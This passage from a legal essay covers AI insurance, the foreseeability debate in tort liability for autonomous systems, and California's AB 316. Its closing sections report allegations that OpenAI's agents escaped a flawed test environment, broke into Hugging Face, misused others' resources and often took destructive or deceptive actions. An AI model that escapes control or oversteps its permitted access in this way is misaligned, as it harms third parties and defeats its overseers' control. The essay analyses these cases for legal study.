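Companies can now buy insurance designed for AI, but only in modest amounts. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product that pays when a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla launched liability cover in April 2025, backed by the Lloyd's of London market, and offers up to $25 million per customer, according to CSIS. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which emerged in July 2025, offers up to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover, far less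 than the claims it faces.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires its customers to obtain certification under a safety standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. This arrangement closely resembles the Registry's inspection and premium, perhaps by coincidence. Tying premiums to inspections is a common idea, and *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends basing AI premiums on safety standards and certification. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (October 2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions, and cover the remaining risk. Continuous monitoring would help with agents that change after inspection.

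However, the policies from Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are liability insurance, so they depend on the legal system that Karnow expected to fail. This is probably not a serious obstacle for most current agents. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in an actuaries' magazine, describes agents as tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners, and calls this principle "not in serious dispute". But a court that attributed each agent to an owner would still not know which of Alef's many owners should pay.

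Meanwhile, many ordinary insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions that year, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests, according to CSIS. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. This wording avoids the disputes over proximate cause that Karnow expected from exclusions, but it could let Berkley refuse to pay because someone had merely alleged that AI was involved, while the Registry would pay for damage to which a certified agent had contributed.

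John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, wrote in November that exclusions were spreading and that most of the businesses brokers serve had not checked their cover. But insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained one and said it had no plans to use it.

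Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the worries about insurability are exaggerated. Existing policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect dedicated cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, but it took about 20 years to mature. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Competition could weaken certification too. Karnow expected the Turing Registry to have competitors, and a registry could attract developers by making its inspections easy to pass. Airlines and hotels would then have to decide which registries' certificates to trust.

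## The 2016 chapter and the dispute over foreseeability

### One robot instead of many programs

Karnow returned to the question in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), which became a chapter of the book *Robot Law* in 2016. He argued that people and companies that sell or use autonomous robots would probably not be liable under negligence or strict liability.

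Karnow called a robot "autonomous" only if it generates its own heuristics, the rules of thumb it uses to solve problems. A robot vacuum that follows a programmed path around the furniture would not qualify, but one that worked out for itself that it could clean faster by shoving the furniture aside might. Karnow left out the drones of the time, including armed ones, because they were not autonomous in this sense.

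The argument depends on foreseeability, which matters in negligence and, through proximate cause, in strict liability. If nobody could have foreseen the heuristic a robot invented, both kinds of claim are likely to fail.

This is less convincing for strict liability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) says that foreseeability does not play the same structural role in claims over defective designs or missing warnings as it does in negligence. In some states, for example, a jury can find a design defective because it was less safe than ordinary users expect. The maker's claim that it did not expect the robot's behavior would not help it much there, because the users did not expect that behavior either.

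The robot in the chapter is a physical machine that someone sold and someone deployed, so a court would have obvious defendants. It would not have to choose among thousands of short-lived programs, as it would with Alef. This removes the half of the 1996 argument that was hardest to answer and leaves only the half about foreseeability.

Karnow was also more hopeful about tort law than he had been in 1996. He speculated that it might one day apply to autonomous robots, though courts would apply its tests differently. Robots would need something like common sense, so that the heuristics they developed were less bizarre. People would also have to live and work with robots long enough to learn what to expect of them. The harm robots did would then be foreseeable, and their sellers and users could be liable for it.

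People have learned to predict dogs in roughly this way. An owner can't say which visitor the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. The owner has learned a type of harm, though, and people already know many of the types that robots can cause. They don't need years of experience with a heavy machine to know that it might run someone over. Familiarity would help most with new kinds of harm, but the first people to suffer those would get no compensation. It might also become outdated, because a software update can change a robot's behavior overnight.

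### Scholars for and against

Matthew Scherer raised a similar worry in a 2016 article on regulating AI. He warned that if courts thought a learning system's behavior too unforeseeable to blame on its designers, its victims might have no way to get compensation. Abungu counts Scherer among several writers who echo the scholar Yavar Bathaee, who asked how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot.

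Rachum-Twaig (2020) went further, describing the actions of AI-based robots as almost inherently unforeseeable and arguing that neither negligence nor products liability is an adequate framework for them. He proposed extra duties for the companies behind the robots, such as monitoring them, building in emergency brakes, and continuing to issue software patches. A company would be liable if it neglected these duties, and otherwise only the ordinary rules would apply.

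In 1996, Karnow objected that people would discover which global controls they needed only after something had gone wrong. The objection is weaker against an emergency brake, because someone can stop a robot without having predicted why it would misbehave. The brake would be less useful against mistakes that nobody notices in time.

Pinchas Huberman, a legal theorist who cites Karnow's chapter, approaches the problem through corrective justice, the view that tort law exists to make people repair the wrongs they have done to others, not to discourage accidents or spread their cost. Foreseeability matters a great deal on this view, because it is hard to say that a robot's owner wronged a stranger by failing to prevent something no reasonable person would have expected. A judge who shared Karnow's view that proximate cause is a matter of policy could relax the foreseeability requirement for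 good enough policy reasons, but a judge who believed in corrective justice would have less room to do so.

Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* draws on the rule that makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work. The rule is attractive because the employer need not have been careless or have foreseen the particular mistake. However, the employee must normally have committed a tort, so a court would need a standard for judging the machine's conduct. It could perhaps ask whether a person doing the same job would have been negligent in acting as the machine did.

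Other scholars think courts can manage with existing law. F. Patrick Hubbard defended existing tort law in another chapter of *Robot Law*. Ryan Calo, one of the book's editors, expects courts to cope with most injuries caused by robots and to struggle only when a robot causes a wholly new category of harm. Abungu lists him with Scherer, but Calo's position is much milder.

### The hybrid car

Calo illustrated the difficulty in a 2015 article with an imaginary hybrid car. Its designers give it the goal of using less fuel and some freedom to experiment. The car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its gasoline engine overnight in the garage to charge the battery, and the exhaust kills the people in the house. The designers knew that the car might crash, but they never imagined that it could kill people this way.

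The designers' lawyer would describe the harm narrowly and ask whether a reasonable carmaker would have expected a car to teach itself to charge its battery by running its engine all night in a closed garage. A reasonable carmaker almost certainly would not have. The family's lawyer would describe the harm broadly and ask whether a reasonable carmaker would have expected engine exhaust to injure someone. It would have, since people have known for about as long as there have been cars that running one in a closed garage can kill. The two lawyers may agree on every fact of the accident. Whether the carmaker can be liable depends on the level of generality, meaning how broadly the court describes the harm.

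A court could describe the harm in too much detail or too little. With enough detail, every accident is unforeseeable, even an ordinary collision, because no one could have predicted that those two cars would collide on that corner. If the harm is described only as "a car hurts someone", every injury a car causes is foreseeable and the test excludes none of them.

One sensible way to choose a description of the injury is to ask what risk made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose the family argues that the designers should have prevented the software from starting the engine in an enclosed space. That precaution guards against exhaust, so injury from exhaust is the right description, and the deaths were foreseeable. If the designers' only mistake was to test the brakes badly, the deaths are unrelated to the risk their carelessness created, and the family should lose.

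Under this approach, victims would still have to show that a reasonable designer would have thought of the precaution. The family could probably show this, because the designers had allowed software to start a gasoline engine with nobody in the car. It would be harder to show if nobody could have named a useful precaution in advance. Perhaps Calo has such cases in mind when he makes an exception for new categories of harm, but it is surprisingly difficult to think of one. Karnow's Alef and Calo's car both behave in strange ways, but they cause familiar kinds of harm, namely plane crashes and carbon monoxide poisoning.

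### Unpredictability as a design choice

Several recent writers want courts to describe the harm broadly. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Maarten Herbosch similarly argues that it is enough if a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. He thinks negligence law needs targeted refinements for AI, not an overhaul.

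Abungu, who does not discuss Karnow, agrees with them and adds a reason for the law to favor the victim. He argues that AI's unpredictability results from what he calls abstraction choices, and is not a natural property of AI. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers likewise decide what to leave out. They could use simple decision trees or explicit rules, which people can follow step by step, but they prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate. When they train a system by reinforcement learning, they specify what earns a reward and let the system find a way to earn it. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for developers to escape liability because of unpredictability they chose to create.

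His main proposal concerns the duty of care. American courts can consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence case: when the judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, when the jury decides whether the defendant breached it, and when the jury decides whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. Judges can dismiss a case for lack of duty before any jury hears it. States such as Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most still do, and many of their courts look closely at the facts of the particular case.

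Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to assign operating rooms, and the agent moves an urgent heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state whose courts examine the particular facts, the developer could argue that the mistake arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. Abungu fears that a judge might accept this and end the case. He proposes that judges deciding whether the developer of an autonomous agent owed a duty treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against human intentions or values).

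The proposal covers only claims against developers for personal injury. It would not help a hotel that lost bookings because of a travel agent program, one of Karnow's main examples.

Abungu would not change the law on breach and proximate cause, because he thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance. But he notes that a plaintiff can lose on proximate cause if the harm happened through an unexpected chain of events. The developer of the hospital agent could therefore make the same argument to the jury. A jury might well be less sympathetic than a judge, but the legal question would be just as unsettled. Weil's proposal addresses Karnow's argument more directly, because it applies to proximate cause.

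### What a developer could reply

A developer could admit to choosing an unpredictable method and still deny that the injury was foreseeable, because a developer can expect surprises without knowing what kind they will be. Karnow had already argued that expecting complex software to do some kind of damage is not enough, and Abungu's category of any personal injury from misuse, misalignment or malfunction is not much more specific.

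The developer could also argue that the choice was a good one. Suppose an opaque scheduling agent wrongly delays 2 urgent patients in every 10,000, and a system of explicit rules delays 5. A hospital that used the rules could explain each mistake, but it would make two and a half times as many. Abungu acknowledges that developers often reject simpler methods because they are less accurate, and that the risks of these design choices are inseparable from their benefits. For an agent that must handle almost any request, there may be no simple alternative.

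Abungu replies that the developer could owe a duty without being liable, because it could still show that it designed and tested the agent with reasonable care. This is fair, but it suggests that his point about design choices belongs mainly under breach. Choosing an opaque system may have been careless if explicit rules would have worked almost as well in the hospital, but it probably wasn't if those rules would have led to more deaths.

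He also considers an objection from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that liability for unforeseeable harm will not make anyone more careful, since people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that developers could still take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. Rachum-Twaig's emergency brakes and monitoring are better examples, because they do not require developers to give up accuracy.

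### California's Assembly Bill 316

California has settled part of this dispute by statute. In January 2025, Assembly Member Krell introduced *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) to bar anyone who developed or used AI from arguing in defense that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's labor federation among the supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among the opponents. The bill as introduced did not address evidence on causation or foreseeability. In September the Senate amended it to clarify which defenses and evidence would remain available, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The governor approved it in October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

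Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute expressly lets defendants raise any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability".

If the family in Calo's example sued in California today, the carmaker could not argue in its defense that the car ran the engine autonomously. It could still argue that no reasonable carmaker would have expected the car to poison anyone. The statute therefore rules out the simplest argument for Karnow's conclusion but not the one he made, which depends on whether the harm was foreseeable.

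In practice, it may be hard to distinguish evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows, from the defense it forbids. A developer who followed Karnow in calling the program's decision a superseding cause could present this as such evidence, and the plaintiff could object that it is the forbidden defense. A judge would probably have to admit evidence about what the developer could have expected but bar the argument that the program's independence was itself an excuse. The statute does not specify how broadly to describe the harm.

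### The claims against OpenAI

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The nonprofit is suing under California's computer crime law and cites the new statute, section 1714.46, to head off the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

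The nonprofit may face bigger problems than foreseeability. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone else to, but a company that should have foreseen something did not necessarily know about it. Because the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than the nonprofit's, OpenAI could also argue that section 1714.46, which refers to harm to "the plaintiff", does not apply.

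California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit against OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

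Bonta uses the agents' unpredictability as evidence against OpenAI. He alleges that the company was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. Karnow had argued that such unpredictability would excuse the people who ran the programs. Bonta's answer depends on describing the harm broadly, as the risk that agents skilled at hacking might escape and hack someone. OpenAI could describe it more narrowly, as an escape through a software flaw nobody had known about. This defense looks weaker than the carmaker's in Calo's example, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into computers and a break-in was the most obvious risk.

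According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents before the attack can help show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A reasonable lab might be expected to guard against a problem that every major lab has identified, though much would depend on when they identified it.

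These allegations are unproven, and even a victory for Bonta might not settle whether tort law can compensate the victims of such an attack. He sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and he wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties and take away profits from the practices he objects to. A court could do all of this without deciding whether OpenAI's negligence was the proximate cause of any particular loss.

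Florida's suit over ChatGPT comes closer to ordinary tort law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that in June the state included negligence and strict liability among its claims. But the case concerns a chatbot that OpenAI sells to the public, so it is unlikely to test what happens when many agents with different owners cause harm together.
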